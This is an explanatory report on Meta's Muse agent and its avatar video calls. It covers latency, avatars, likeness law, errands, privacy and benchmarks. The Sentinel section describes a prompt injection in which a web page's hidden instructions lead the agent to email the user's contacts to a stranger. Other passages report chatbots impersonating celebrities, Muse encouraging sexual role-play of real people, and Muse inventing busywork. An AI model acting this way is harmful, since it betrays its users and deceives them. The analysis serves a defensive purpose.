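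The 870 milliseconds cover only the delay before a reply starts. The model must then sustain 25 frames a second, and a system can do well on either measure without doing well on the other. IT之家 gives the delay as a single number, without a range or a description of the connection, so users on a weak mobile network may wait longer.

The model also has to keep generating small movements, such as a blink or a shift of the eyes, during those 22 frames. If the avatar froze whenever the user stopped talking, every reply would begin with what looked like a bad connection. The "first picture" in Meta's measurement is presumably the first one that belongs to the answer, since the avatar is already on the screen.

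When the user interrupts, the phone has to discard the unplayed frames along with the unplayed speech. But the model would normally continue from the last frame it generated, which the user never saw. If Muse's hand rose in the discarded frames, the next block would begin with the hand already in the air, and the user would see it jump. To prevent this, the server has to go back to the last frame the user saw and continue from there. Keeping a small reserve of frames on the phone makes this correction easier, because there are fewer to discard, but it also gives less protection against a slow network.

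### How the avatar reacts while it listens

Meta says the avatar reacts while the user talks, "so you can tell it's following along." To do this, the avatar model must get some signal besides the shared speech tokens, because while Muse is silent, its own tokens represent silence and contain nothing about what the user is saying.

That signal could come from the voice model. If Muse Realtime Voice processes the user's speech continuously, it can pass on a summary of what it has heard along with the tokens for silence. Or a separate program could detect pauses, laughter and changes of pitch in the user's voice and send simple instructions such as "nod" or "smile". The simplest option is a set of general listening movements that the avatar repeats regardless of what the user says.

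These methods would look different in practice. Suppose a user says cheerfully, "Well, they've cancelled my flight." A program that follows only the voice might make the avatar smile. To make the avatar look concerned, the program has to process the meaning of the words before the user finishes speaking. A model has to learn such reactions from videos of people listening, paired with the speech they heard. Ordinary videos of people talking to a camera contain almost no footage of this kind.

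Timing is harder for a listening face than for a speaking one. If a system generated video in 12-frame blocks, a user's laugh would arrive on average halfway through a block, about 240 milliseconds before the next one began. Generating the picture would add another 300 milliseconds and the network 100, so the avatar would smile roughly two-thirds of a second after the laugh. That delay is fine for a nod at the end of a sentence but a little long for a reaction to a joke.

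Meta's statement that users can tell Muse is following along therefore calls for some caution, because an avatar that nodded at every pause would give the same impression even if the model had understood nothing. A better test would be to say sentences with different meanings in the same tone and see whether the avatar's expression changed. The user reports that 智东西 collected mention lip movement and synchronisation but don't describe a test like this.

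### The invisible watermark

According to 智东西, Meta's system also embeds an invisible watermark in the video so that its source can be traced. Such a watermark usually consists of tiny changes to the brightness or colour of many pixels, in a pattern that detection software is designed to recognise.

The pattern has to survive heavy compression. Uncompressed, at 24 bits per pixel, Muse's video would need about 206 megabits a second, while a video call of this size might use one or two. Compression saves space by discarding fine detail, including faint patterns. The length of the video compensates for this, because combining n frames makes the pattern stand out √n times more clearly if it is the same in every frame and the interference is random. Ten seconds of video contain 250 frames, so the pattern would stand out almost 16 times more clearly than in a single frame.

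This kind of watermark is useful after someone has saved or shared a recording, when it can help a platform establish that the video came from Muse. It doesn't help a person who watches the video without a detector. A missing watermark proves very little, since editing may have damaged it or the video may come from a generator that never added one.

### How Muse compares with published systems

Avatar-Forever is the closest match in picture size and speed. According to ComfyUI Wiki, its 22-billion-parameter network generates 27.2 frames a second on a single H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia.

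| | Muse Realtime Avatar | Avatar-Forever |
|---|---|---|
| Frame size | 448 × 768 | 768 × 512 |
| Frames per second | 25 | 27.2 |
| Time per frame | 40 ms | 36.8 ms |
| Pixels per second | 8.6 million | 10.7 million |

Pixels per second is a fair comparison because both figures describe finished video. Avatar-Forever produces about a quarter more pixels per second than Muse, so Meta's resolution and frame rate are not in themselves exceptional for late 2026. Muse may not need more, since its avatar often appears in a small window beside the text.

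Meta's 870-millisecond figure for Muse covers a whole conversation system, including the time it takes to compose an answer. An audio-driven avatar model starts with existing speech, so it would be unfair to compare its delay with Muse's. Pixel counts also don't measure how natural the movement looks or how good the face still looks after half an hour. To compare those qualities, the same viewers would have to judge both systems with the same characters and speech.

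The research systems are more useful as a guide to how quickly the field is moving. The first version of *Live Avatar* reached 20 frames a second on five H800 chips, Nvidia's H100 variant for the Chinese market, or four frames a second per chip. Eight months later, Avatar-Forever produced almost seven times as many per chip with a larger network. The ratio is rough because the chips and test settings differ, but the settings alone are unlikely to explain a change of that size.

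Muse probably uses some of these techniques or similar ones, because it has to meet the same deadlines and avoid the same drift. This is an inference, since the accounts in IT之家 and 智东西 describe the shared speech tokens but do not mention diffusion, distillation, an assembly line of chips or a stored reference picture.

Cost is one reason to expect a lighter design than Avatar-Forever's. Each call needs its own video, so Meta can't spread the cost of generating it over many viewers, as it could with a recorded clip. If each call occupied a whole H100 at an assumed price of $2 an hour, generating video for a user who talked for an hour a day would cost Meta $60 a month, three times the price of the cheaper Muse subscription. Meta could reduce this by using a smaller network or running several calls on one chip. It also avoids the expense of video when users choose voice only.

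## What can users change about Muse, and where can they share it?

A new Muse looks like Jolly, the agent's furry cartoon mascot. The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot* (2026) likened it to a cross between a baked bean and an Ewok from *Star Wars*. IT之家 reports that users can replace Jolly with a person, an animal or another figure. A reviewer for The Verge turned Muse into a purple cat, according to a summary in AInauten's *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*.

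### Replacing Jolly

The new character also appears in calls. Zuckerberg talked to his own character, Agrippa, at Connect, and 智东西 collected more examples after the 5 November release. Wang's Muse is Euler, a white puppy in a green jacket. One user on X talked to Donna, a red-haired cartoon character, and another to Rem, a blue-haired anime character. The three examples from X don't show whether Muse would animate a photograph of a real person.

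Muse's appearance doesn't limit the roles it can play. Wang asked Euler, a puppy, to act as a boss who had called him in for posting too many memes. Euler asked whether he had posted them during working hours and whether people might think the company endorsed them, then advised him to add a disclaimer. In one of Meta's own videos, a Muse in a cowboy hat plays a hiring manager. So a user can ask to rehearse with a stern interviewer without designing a new avatar.

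Meta didn't explain in its announcement how users make a new character or which requests Muse refuses. Users might type a description, upload a picture or do both. If they type a description, a model has to generate the picture, and they may need several attempts to get what they want. Uploading a picture determines the character's appearance immediately, but also makes copying a particular person much easier.

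Meta already has a model, Muse Image, that can work either way. According to Meta, it accepts text and pictures in the same prompt and can combine people, clothing and surroundings from several pictures. It can also edit one picture over several rounds, so a user could ask for a cat and then for purple fur. Muse may use this model to create avatars, but Meta's announcement of the calls doesn't mention it.

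The starting picture also affects what the avatar can do later. A portrait that ends at the shoulders is enough for a call in a small window. But if the same character has to dance, the model must generate its legs and shoes, and it may generate different ones for the next clip unless the system saves the first result.

### Choosing a voice

Meta offers hundreds of voices and gives "the energy of a New Yorker or the flair of a pirate" as examples. Users can ask Muse for a different voice or browse them in the settings. At Connect, Meta showed several characters that users could combine with different voice styles.

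One speech model can produce many voices. In many systems, the model receives a few seconds of recorded speech before the conversation starts and continues in the same voice. Other systems store each voice as a list of numbers that describes its sound. Either way, adding a voice takes little more than one new recording, so a menu of several hundred is practical. Meta doesn't explain in its announcement how Muse produces its voices.

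Zuckerberg said at Connect that users would be able to describe the voice they wanted for Muse and adjust its pace and accent, according to 智东西. Meta's November announcement mentions only a choice among existing voices, so some of these controls may have come later or not at all.

Pace matters in a call because users can't skim speech as they can text. A 75-word answer takes 30 seconds at 150 words a minute and 25 seconds at 180. The phone could play finished sound faster, but it would have to speed up the video by the same amount to keep the lips in time. If the voice model speaks faster, the avatar should keep up without correction, because the same speech tokens drive the voice and the avatar. An accent, however, has to come from the voice model, because it changes the vowels, consonants and melody of a sentence.

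Letting users describe a voice freely carries a greater risk of imitation than offering a fixed menu. Meta can get consent from the person behind each voice on a menu. A user who can describe any voice could ask for a husky American woman's voice, aged about forty, and keep adjusting it until it sounded like a specific actress. Even a menu can cause a dispute. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices at the time, after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like hers. OpenAI replied that the voice belonged to a different actress.

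### Dancing clips

Users can also turn their avatar into a dancing video, which Wang demonstrated on X the day Meta released the calls, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*. They can share the video on Instagram, Facebook or WhatsApp, IT之家 reports. On Instagram, they can post it to Stories, which normally disappear after 24 hours.

Meta's announcement doesn't describe any built-in way to share a call, and the user who talked to Rem posted a screen recording. A recording of a call can reveal much more than a dance can, including the user's voice, plans and friends. In Meta's cooking advertisement, for instance, Muse names a friend the user could invite. Anyone who posted a similar call would publish the friend's name too.

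Shared clips also give Meta free advertising. The A.V. Club, citing Futurism, reported that Wang and other Meta employees posted sexualised memes of Jolly in September, apparently to promote Muse. GitHub and Spotify posted milder versions to advertise their own connections to Muse. A user's dancing avatar can reach people in the same way, but through a friend instead of a company.

It is unclear whether viewers will see a label identifying these clips as AI-made. The watermark in Meta's live video is invisible to them. Since 2024, Meta has put an "AI info" label on some Facebook and Instagram posts because the file contains a standard sign of AI generation or the poster disclosed that AI was used. A dancing clip from Muse could get this label if Meta includes such a sign in the file, but neither IT之家 nor Meta's announcement mentions such a sign.

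Labeling clips is also harder on WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipients can read them. Meta's servers therefore can't inspect a clip and add a label as it is sent. Either Muse would have to put the label into the picture beforehand, or the app on the phone would have to add it. Few people would mistake a dancing Jolly for a real animal, so the label matters mainly for avatars that look like real people.

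### What Muse takes from Instagram

Content can also move from Instagram to Muse. Meta said at the launch that Muse could turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Users choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets.

*Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (Bell, 24 November 2026) reported that Instagram would prompt people to use Muse to sort their saved content. Saved posts are useful to an agent because they record what a person intends to cook, buy or visit. But most of them come from other people, who probably didn't expect an agent to process them.

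None of this means that Muse makes avatars from Instagram photographs. Meta tried something similar with still pictures in July but had to withdraw it within days.

### Who owns Rem?

Rem comes from *Re:Zero*, a Japanese novel series that became an anime. In the user's recording, her mouth moves as she talks, but 智东西 doesn't describe her voice.

The recording shows that Meta's checks, whatever they are, allowed at least one user to give Muse the look of a well-known character, but it doesn't show that Meta approves. A filter that rejects the name "Rem" might still accept a request for a maid with short blue hair, and the user could have added the name afterwards. A stricter system would also compare the finished picture with known characters, but Meta would then have to decide how much resemblance is too much, since many anime characters have blue hair.

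Under US law, the face and the voice raise separate issues. Copyright can protect a distinctive fictional character that keeps recognisable traits from one work to the next. The owner has the exclusive right to copy the character and to make new works with it, and animating Rem involves both.

The user's best defence would be fair use, an exception that depends on four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial
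- the nature of the original work
- how much of it the user took
- the effect on the market for the original

A private call with Rem earns the user no money and is unlikely to stop anyone from buying the novels. But the user copied her whole appearance and posted the recording publicly. Fans have posted drawings of their favourite characters for decades, usually without being sued, so the owner of *Re:Zero* would have little reason to sue one person.

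Meta has more to lose because it runs a commercial service that may produce such characters for many users, and a company that holds the rights to Rem might want to sell an official talking version. Disney and Universal made a similar complaint when they sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. If a user uploads the picture, Meta can argue that the user made the copy, but that argument is weaker if Meta's own model draws Rem from a written request.

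Copyright doesn't protect the sound of a voice itself. But Rem's voice in the anime is a real actress's voice, and real people have a different kind of protection.

### What the law says about real people

Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. California's statute prohibits knowingly using a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without their consent. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, explicitly covers simulated voices.

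Imitating a singer's voice was legally risky even before AI. In the 1980s Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford commercial, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The commercial used none of Midler's recordings, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could violate the singer's rights under California law.

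These rules apply most clearly to advertising. A business that promotes its products with an avatar resembling an actor runs a much greater legal risk than someone who privately rehearses a speech with the same avatar and isn't selling anything. Meta falls between the two, because it sells subscriptions to a service in which users may choose the face. The courts would have to decide whether Meta or the user is using the actor's likeness.

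The First Amendment gives some protection to parody and other creative uses. California's courts ask whether the new work adds enough to the likeness to transform it into something new. A caricature that comments on a politician would probably pass this test, but an avatar that faithfully copies an actress and helps with shopping probably would not.

The categories can easily overlap. One of Wang's memes parodied the 2024 film *Challengers* by placing Jolly in bed with two men, who The A.V. Club thought looked somewhat like the actors Mike Faist and Josh O'Connor. The meme was a joke, but Wang is a Meta executive and posted it while promoting a Meta product.

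### Meta's celebrity chatbots

Meta's announcement of the avatars contains no rule about celebrities or copyrighted characters. Clips shared on Facebook or Instagram fall under those platforms' terms, which forbid posts that violate other people's rights, including intellectual property rights. For characters that users talk to, the best guide is what Meta said about an earlier product.

That product was AI Studio, which Meta (2024) introduced as a place for anyone to create and share AI characters. Creators could also build AI versions of themselves to talk to their fans.

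In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez, without their permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. During several weeks of testing by Reuters, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real celebrities and routinely made sexual advances. When asked for intimate pictures, some chatbots of adult celebrities produced realistic images of them in lingerie or in the bath.

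Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the tools should not have produced such pictures and blamed poor enforcement of the company's rules. Those rules allowed images of public figures but prohibited nude or sexually suggestive ones. They also prohibited direct impersonation but allowed celebrity characters labeled as parody. Reuters found that some of these characters had no label. Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before the story appeared.

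A parody label can prevent confusion, but it doesn't replace the celebrity's consent. It also works less well in a spoken conversation, because a user listening to a familiar voice may not be looking at the screen.

### What has changed since

The next dispute began when Meta released Muse Image on 7 July 2026. Users could mention a public Instagram account in Meta AI and generate pictures of its owner. Instagram's *New Effects in Stories from Meta AI* (2026) suggested using this for birthday cards and jokes about group trips. People who didn't want to appear in these pictures had to find a setting under "Sharing and Reuse" that existed only in the mobile app.

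Hollywood objected because the feature was on by default. The talent agency CAA called for stronger protection the next day (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). It wanted Meta to protect everyone by default (中财网, 2026, *Meta新AI工具上线*). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also insisted that the feature be opt-in. Meta replied that the pictures carried watermarks, that the feature excluded private accounts and users under 18, and that adults could opt out in two steps.

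This reply didn't answer the main objection. People have to know about a feature before they can opt out of it, and the pictures may already exist by then. Meta removed the feature after three days of protest (Stan, 2026, *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*). Ordinary users had complained along with the agency and the union (Lindsay, 2026, *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*). Instagram admitted that the feature had "missed the mark".

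On 10 August, Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters in AI Studio. It said it wanted to focus on products powered by Muse Spark, and didn't mention likenesses. Existing characters stayed online, and Meta said it was moving them to its newest models. Muse came out four weeks later and again let people design a character to talk to.

An AI Studio character could be public, so a single imitation of Taylor Swift could talk to millions of people. A Muse avatar belongs to one user's agent, and others see it only if that user shares a clip or recording. This limits how far an imitation can spread, but it also makes the person being copied less likely to find out.

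Meta's safeguards for Muse already appear to have failed in written conversations. On 12 November, *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026) reported that Muse had exchanged sexual messages while playing real people. A woman named Vanniall tested whether Muse would stop a fan scenario that pushed boundaries, and found that it encouraged the behaviour. The report concerns what Muse wrote, so it doesn't establish that users can also give it a real person's face. But a filter that checks only the avatar's picture would not prevent this kind of impersonation, because Muse can play a celebrity while still looking like Jolly.

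In 2024 Meta began testing facial recognition to detect fraudulent advertisements, comparing the faces in them with the profile pictures of public figures. A similar check could stop a user from uploading a photograph of a film star, but it would not protect a former partner or a classmate who isn't a public figure. For them, Meta would need to get the person's consent before animating the picture. OpenAI took this approach when it launched its Sora video app in September 2025. People had to record themselves before the app would put them into videos, and they could decide who else could use their likeness.

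## What can Muse do during a call, and what data does it use?

During a call, Muse's voice model can keep up the conversation while the agent reads email, searches the web or fills a shopping basket on its virtual machine. Meta's videos for the 5 November release illustrate this with a mock job interview and a kitchen scene, both of which 智东西 describes.

### The interview and the email

In the first video, a woman asks Muse to play a hiring manager for practice, then email the recruiter to confirm the date. Muse asks about her background, and she mentions ten years in sales, an MBA and a coffee business she started. Muse advises her to open with the business because it shows that she takes responsibility.

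The interview needs only speech, since Muse can ask questions and comment on the answers without opening any account. The email needs the virtual machine. Meta's announcement doesn't explain how the voice model passes a task to the agent, but the job has to go roughly like this:

1. The system recognises that the request contains a task for later and passes it to the agent.
2. The agent opens the woman's email account and finds the recruiter's last message, which contains the address and probably the date.
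3. The agent writes a reply.
4. Sentinel, the program that checks everything Muse tries to send, holds the email until the woman approves it.
5. The email goes out, and Muse adds it to the record of its actions.

The agent can search and write during the practice interview, so the draft email may be ready before the interview ends. But if the woman mentions halfway through that she can no longer come on Thursday, the email will confirm the wrong day unless that remark also reaches the agent.

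She must also have connected her email beforehand. Meta lets users choose whether Muse can only read their email or also send it, and Axios reports that they can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. 智东西's description of the video shows how Muse conducts an interview, but it ends with the career advice and doesn't mention the email again, so we can't judge from it how well Muse finishes the errand.

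Background work also uses tokens from a weekly allowance. The free version includes up to 100 million a week, according to SiliconANGLE. *Meta Now Lets AI Handle Phone Calls for Paying Users* (Grace L., 2026) reports that the subscriptions include 500 million a week for $20 a month and 3 billion a week for $100 a month. Meta's announcement of the calls doesn't explain how speech counts towards these limits. If Muse used 100 speech tokens a second, as Moshi does, 100 million would last 278 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. Errands could use the allowance much faster. An agent that rereads 50,000 tokens of notes and web pages at each of 100 steps uses 5 million tokens, so 20 such errands would use up the free weekly allowance.

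### Is a spoken "yes" enough?

Meta promised at the launch that Muse would check with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Meta didn't explain in the launch announcement or the announcement of the calls how this works during a call. Muse may accept a spoken "yes", or it may send the same written request as before and wait for a tap.

Spoken approval would suit the situations that Meta advertises, because a cook gains little from talking to Muse if she has to wash her hands to approve each order. Muse could hold its requests until after the call, but a restaurant table might be gone by then.

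A spoken "yes" can come from anyone in the room or on television. Muse Voice Transcribe tells speakers apart, but distinguishing two voices doesn't by itself show which one belongs to the account's owner.

Spoken approval could also weaken Sentinel, which is useful because Meta keeps it separate from Muse. If Muse opens a web page with hidden instructions for agents to email the user's contact list to a stranger, and follows them, Sentinel holds the email and asks the user for approval. Muse can't interfere if the user answers by tapping a button connected directly to Sentinel. But if Muse asks the question aloud and reports the answer, Sentinel has to rely on the same program that followed the hidden instructions. Meta could solve this by letting Sentinel process the spoken answer itself.

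Link's single-use card numbers add another safeguard for payments. Muse can also use stored passwords without seeing them, including those that users type into its browser. However, if a user speaks a password during a call, the voice model would have to process it before any secure storage could hide it. Meta doesn't discuss this case in its launch announcement, and users would do better to type their passwords.

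### When Muse mishears

Meta warns users of its Muse Voice Transcribe demo that transcripts may be inaccurate. Its announcement of the calls does not include this warning or describe how to correct a misheard detail before Muse acts on it.

Some mishearings are easier to catch than others. If Muse mishears the recruiter's name, the agent can still find the right person from her earlier message. A misheard date is riskier because "the thirteenth" and "the thirtieth" sound alike and both make sense, so only the recruiter's message could reveal the mistake. If Muse gets an amount of money wrong, such as hearing a fifteen-dollar limit as fifty, there may be nothing to check it against.

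Suppose a request contains one name, one date and one sum, and the system gets each wrong 3.1% of the time, which is the word error rate Meta reports for Transcribe. The chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − 0.031)³ ≈ 9%

If Muse repeats the details before acting and the user notices nine out of ten errors, the risk falls to about 0.9%. These figures only illustrate the value of checking, because the calls may use a different speech recogniser, and names and numbers are often harder to recognise than ordinary words.

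A written check works better than a spoken one here, because a user can mishear "thirteenth" just as Muse did, while 13 November and 30 November look different on screen. In a voice-only call, Muse could add the day of the week, since "Friday the thirteenth" is hard to confuse with "Monday the thirtieth".

The consequences also depend on whether the user can undo the action. Link's protections include free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases, so a customer who receives five cheeses instead of one may be able to send four back, but the user can't take back an email that the recruiter has already read. Meta's announcements don't explain who pays when Muse mishears a request, the user approves it without noticing the mistake, and the shop refuses a return.

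### Recipes, groceries and a friend

In the kitchen video, the user asks what to eat. Muse suggests restaurants, proposes a recipe that mixes Italian and Mexican cooking, and shows products such as pasta and cheese. It then points out that the user's friend Kristen Kish runs a restaurant nearby and asks whether to invite her over to cook. Kish is a professional chef who hosts the television contest *Top Chef*, so the scene doesn't show a typical user's evening.

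These suggestions need very different data. Muse can propose a recipe from the conversation alone, but it needs a location to suggest restaurants and a shop's catalogue to show groceries. The invitation requires knowing who the user's friends are and what they do. 智东西 doesn't explain where Muse got this information, which could have come from a connected app, an earlier conversation or the script of the advertisement.

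Meta wants Muse to keep such details. It says Muse can act on something a person mentioned only once, such as friends' dietary restrictions when it sends dinner invitations. This helps the host and may prevent an allergic reaction. But a diet can reveal a friend's religion or illness, and that friend may never have used Muse and may not know it has the information. The host can tell Muse to forget it.

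Muse carries no advertising, but Meta expects a commission on sales made through it, so Meta could earn money from Muse's recommendation of a particular cheese. The video, as 智东西 describes it, doesn't show how Muse chose the groceries.

Speech makes that choice more important. A shopper can compare ten cheeses on a web page at a glance, but Muse would need a full minute to describe them aloud, at 15 words each and 150 words a minute. In a voice-only call, it would make sense for Muse to name only one or two. Users who want more options can keep the written conversation open beside the avatar.

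Restaurants may resist agents altogether. According to Axios, the booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. An agent can sometimes avoid such a website by calling the restaurant.

### When Muse phones a business

Muse can call businesses, but these calls are separate from Muse Voice, in which users talk to their own agent. In a business call, Muse talks to a receptionist or customer service worker, and the user isn't on the line.

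On 16 September, Meta expanded a test in which Muse calls US businesses. It opened the feature on 12 November to all paying US subscribers, whose plans start at $20 a month, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*. Muse can make appointments and reservations and wait on hold, according to Bell (2026) in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*. It can also check whether a shop has an item in stock and get quotes from contractors, according to a Reuters report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *Meta Muse is People*. Wang's post, which Grace L. reproduces, also suggests using it to call insurers, cable companies and the Department of Motor Vehicles, which handles driving licences.

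After the call, the user gets a transcript and a summary. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, wrote on X in September that Muse had got through a phone menu, waited on hold and resolved his problem with a customer service worker. This is one success reported by an employee, but it shows that the feature could handle more than a simple booking.

A subscriber could presumably ask Muse during a voice call to phone a business, such as a restaurant, and keep talking to Muse while it makes that call in the background. Meta's announcement of 5 November doesn't describe simultaneous calls like this.

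During the test, people placed some of the calls. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an internal Meta post telling employees that Muse could now pass requests to a "trained human agent", who would place the call. Meta turned this option on for half of its employees and let them opt out, according to *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* reports that one of these calls ended with a racist remark.

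Employees objected on the internal message board. One wrote that a tester had learned only after the call that a human had made it, and was worried about information shared in the belief that only an AI would receive it. Meta said the contractors had extensive training in keeping data safe. An employee replied that training isn't a security mechanism and asked Meta to at least let users choose whether to allow human callers.

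Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that employees' feedback had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the test was meant to help Meta design its privacy protections. He said Meta would release the feature only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures", but didn't specify what Meta would disclose or to whom.

The employees had the better argument about consent. Someone who asks Muse to arrange a medical appointment may not mind software processing the reason for the visit, but may mind a call-centre worker reading it. As Stanciuc observed, Meta's promises about a private virtual machine concern where the software runs and don't cover call-centre workers. Meta had also relied on human trainers for M, a Messenger assistant it began testing in 2015 and closed in 2018. It never automated more than about 30% of M's work.

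It is unclear whether contractors still make any of the calls. In *Meta's Muse AI Used Human Contractors for Calls*, Landes describes the human-caller feature as withdrawn, which is hard to reconcile with Roberts' talk of a later release. Wang's post of 12 November mentions only Muse. All these reports concern calls to businesses, so they are not evidence that a human ever speaks to a user as Muse.

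### Can Muse see the user?

Meta's announcement describes video only of the avatar. It has no instructions for turning on a camera and no examples of things users might show Muse. However, Wang's phrase "video chat", in the post that Gangwar reproduced, suggests video in both directions.

Users see the avatar during a call, but the avatar model most likely gets no camera image of them. Meta had already given the separate Meta AI app live visual recognition through the phone's camera in May, according to TestingCatalog's *Meta to release Muse Spark in Voice Mode and Meta Glasses* (2026). If Muse had gained the same ability in November, Meta would very probably have mentioned it.

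This may change with the AI glasses. 智东西 reports that at Connect, Meta presented a version of Muse that could act on what the glasses' camera captures, such as a product, a leaflet or a list. The camera would usually point at other people and their belongings instead of the user's face.

In September, Shabanov reported finding a tab in an unfinished web version where users could watch Muse's screen as it worked. This viewing also goes one way, so the tab would not let Muse watch the user's screen. Users could already see Muse's browser at launch, but the tab would give it a permanent place next to the conversation. Meta's announcement of 5 November doesn't mention the tab, and it is unclear whether Meta has released it. It would be useful in a call because a user who saw Muse enter the wrong date in a form could interrupt.

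### Recordings

Meta's servers have to process the user's voice to answer a spoken request, but they could delete it afterwards. Meta's announcements of Muse and of the calls don't specify whether Meta stores the audio, a transcript or both, or for how long.

Meta's rules for its other voice products vary too much to show how it handles data from Muse calls. On Quest virtual reality headsets, Meta's privacy notice for its assistant says that the company stores transcripts by default and audio recordings only if the user opts in. For Meta's glasses, *AI GLASSES LEGAL* says that the company keeps transcripts and stored recordings for up to one year. When Meta detects that someone activated the glasses by accident, it deletes the recording within 90 days. Trained human reviewers process some of the data from the headsets and the glasses. In the public demo of Muse Voice Transcribe, Meta promises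 not to store audio.

The gap will matter more when Muse calls become available on the glasses, because users could reasonably assume either that the one-year limit applies or that Muse has its own rule.

Meta may use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they opt out. The launch announcement, which came two months before the calls, doesn't specify whether "interactions" includes the sound of a user's voice. A recording can include details that a transcript leaves out, such as an accent, signs of illness or a child talking in the background.

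Users can also disconnect a service or tell Muse to forget something it has learned, but forgetting is different from deleting a recording. If a user tells Muse to forget a dinner party, Muse may stop mentioning it, but Meta could still have a recording of the call, and the audit trail could still list the invitations. Meta also can't easily remove one conversation from a model that has already been trained on it. The glasses have an option to delete stored voice recordings, but Meta's two Muse announcements don't describe an equivalent for calls.

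Meta planned to offer stronger protection by the end of 2026 through Muse Confidential VM. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the conversations, with a key that only the user holds. According to SiliconANGLE, the machine would run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't inspect. Meta presents its inability to access this data as a new feature, so the current version evidently doesn't guarantee it. Calls would be fully protected only if the voice and avatar models also ran in a sealed environment, because they too receive what the user says.

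### Advertising and age limits

Meta promises that Muse doesn't share a person's conversations, or the data on the virtual machine, with its advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* noted that this promise came from the company with the world's largest behavioural advertising business.

Meta handles data differently for Muse than for its other assistant, Meta AI. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with Meta AI to select advertisements in most countries. Meta AI also personalises its answers using the user's age, gender, location and interests, including which ads they have viewed, according to a Meta help page on the assistant's full-duplex demo. With Muse, users decide which apps to connect.

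Even if Muse shares nothing with Meta's advertising systems, as promised, its purchases could still affect which advertisements a customer sees. Many online shops report their sales to Meta so that it can measure whether advertisements work. If Muse orders running shoes from such a shop, the shop may send Meta a record of the purchase, just as it would if the customer had ordered them directly. The customer might then start to see advertisements for socks. Meta could prevent this by excluding purchases made through Muse from its advertising data, but the launch announcement doesn't mention such a rule.

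Neither the launch announcement nor the announcement of the calls gives a minimum age. Facebook and Instagram accept users from 13, but that doesn't establish the minimum age for an agent that can send email and spend money. An age limit on the account also wouldn't stop a child from picking up a parent's phone during a call and continuing the conversation.

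## How well does it work, and how does it compare with rivals?

Most of the independent evidence on Muse's calls comes from one journalist's test and a few user posts. Jay Peters of The Verge found the replies quick, with occasional pauses, and the avatar "a little uncanny".

The pauses are compatible with Meta's figure of about 870 milliseconds, because a single figure doesn't show how much response times vary. If 19 replies out of 20 start after 750 milliseconds and the twentieth takes three seconds, the average is about 860 milliseconds. A call with 40 replies would still contain two three-second pauses, which the user is likely to remember.

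### What early users reported

智东西 collected several reactions from X within a day of the release, and most were favourable. One user asked Donna, his character, to explain the voice feature, then interrupted to ask which button starts it. Donna told him there was no need to apologise and continued the instructions, and he said the conversation still felt natural. Another user liked the choice of voices and noticed that Muse didn't seem to mistake random room noise for the user repeating its own words, so its echo and noise filtering apparently worked where he was.

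The least favourable report came from the user who had talked to Muse every day, sometimes for more than an hour. When he interrupted an answer, Muse often repeated what it had already told him, and it sometimes started talking before he had finished a sentence.

His complaint deserves more weight than a single post normally would, because people tend to share recordings that went well and a short trial can easily miss an occasional fault. If Muse cut users off once in every 50 turns, someone who tried it for 12 turns would have a 78% chance of never being cut off. An hour-long call with 240 turns would contain about five interruptions. But one person's experience can't show how common the problem is, and his microphone or connection may have contributed to it.

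The longer reviews of Muse are more useful for judging the agent. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, called it "actually pretty good" and liked that new users don't face an intimidating blank page, but he tested it a month before the calls came out. Jonathan Bell (2026), in *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, was less enthusiastic after a couple of weeks. He described a general consensus that Muse can intrude on conversations, defer to the user too much and invent busywork. Excessive deference would be more tiresome in a call than in text, because users can't skim speech.

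### Measuring who talks when

Researchers have built tests for the faults that the daily user described. The best known is Full-Duplex-Bench, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025. It plays recorded or synthetic speech to a model and checks when the model starts talking. According to *An LLM Is All You Need*, the first version covers four situations:

- The user pauses in the middle of a turn, and the model should stay silent (353 samples).
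- The user talks at length, and the model may murmur "mm-hm" but shouldn't take over (55 samples).
- The user finishes, and the model should answer (119 samples).
- The user interrupts, and the model should respond to the interruption (200 samples).

The main score is the takeover rate, the share of samples in which the model takes the turn. A high rate is good after a finished question and bad during a pause. A model that always starts talking as soon as the user goes silent would do very well on the third test and very badly on the first.

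The results in *D2* come close to this. Its full-duplex model, which works in units of 80 milliseconds, responded in 99.2% of cases when the user had finished speaking, and took about half a second to do so. But it stayed silent through only 21.3% of the artificial pauses and interrupted the rest. A competing model, BayLing-Duplex, stayed silent through 72.2% of them, but it took 5.57 seconds to answer a finished question and failed to answer about one in seven. Meta faces the same trade-off with Muse between answering quickly and not interrupting.

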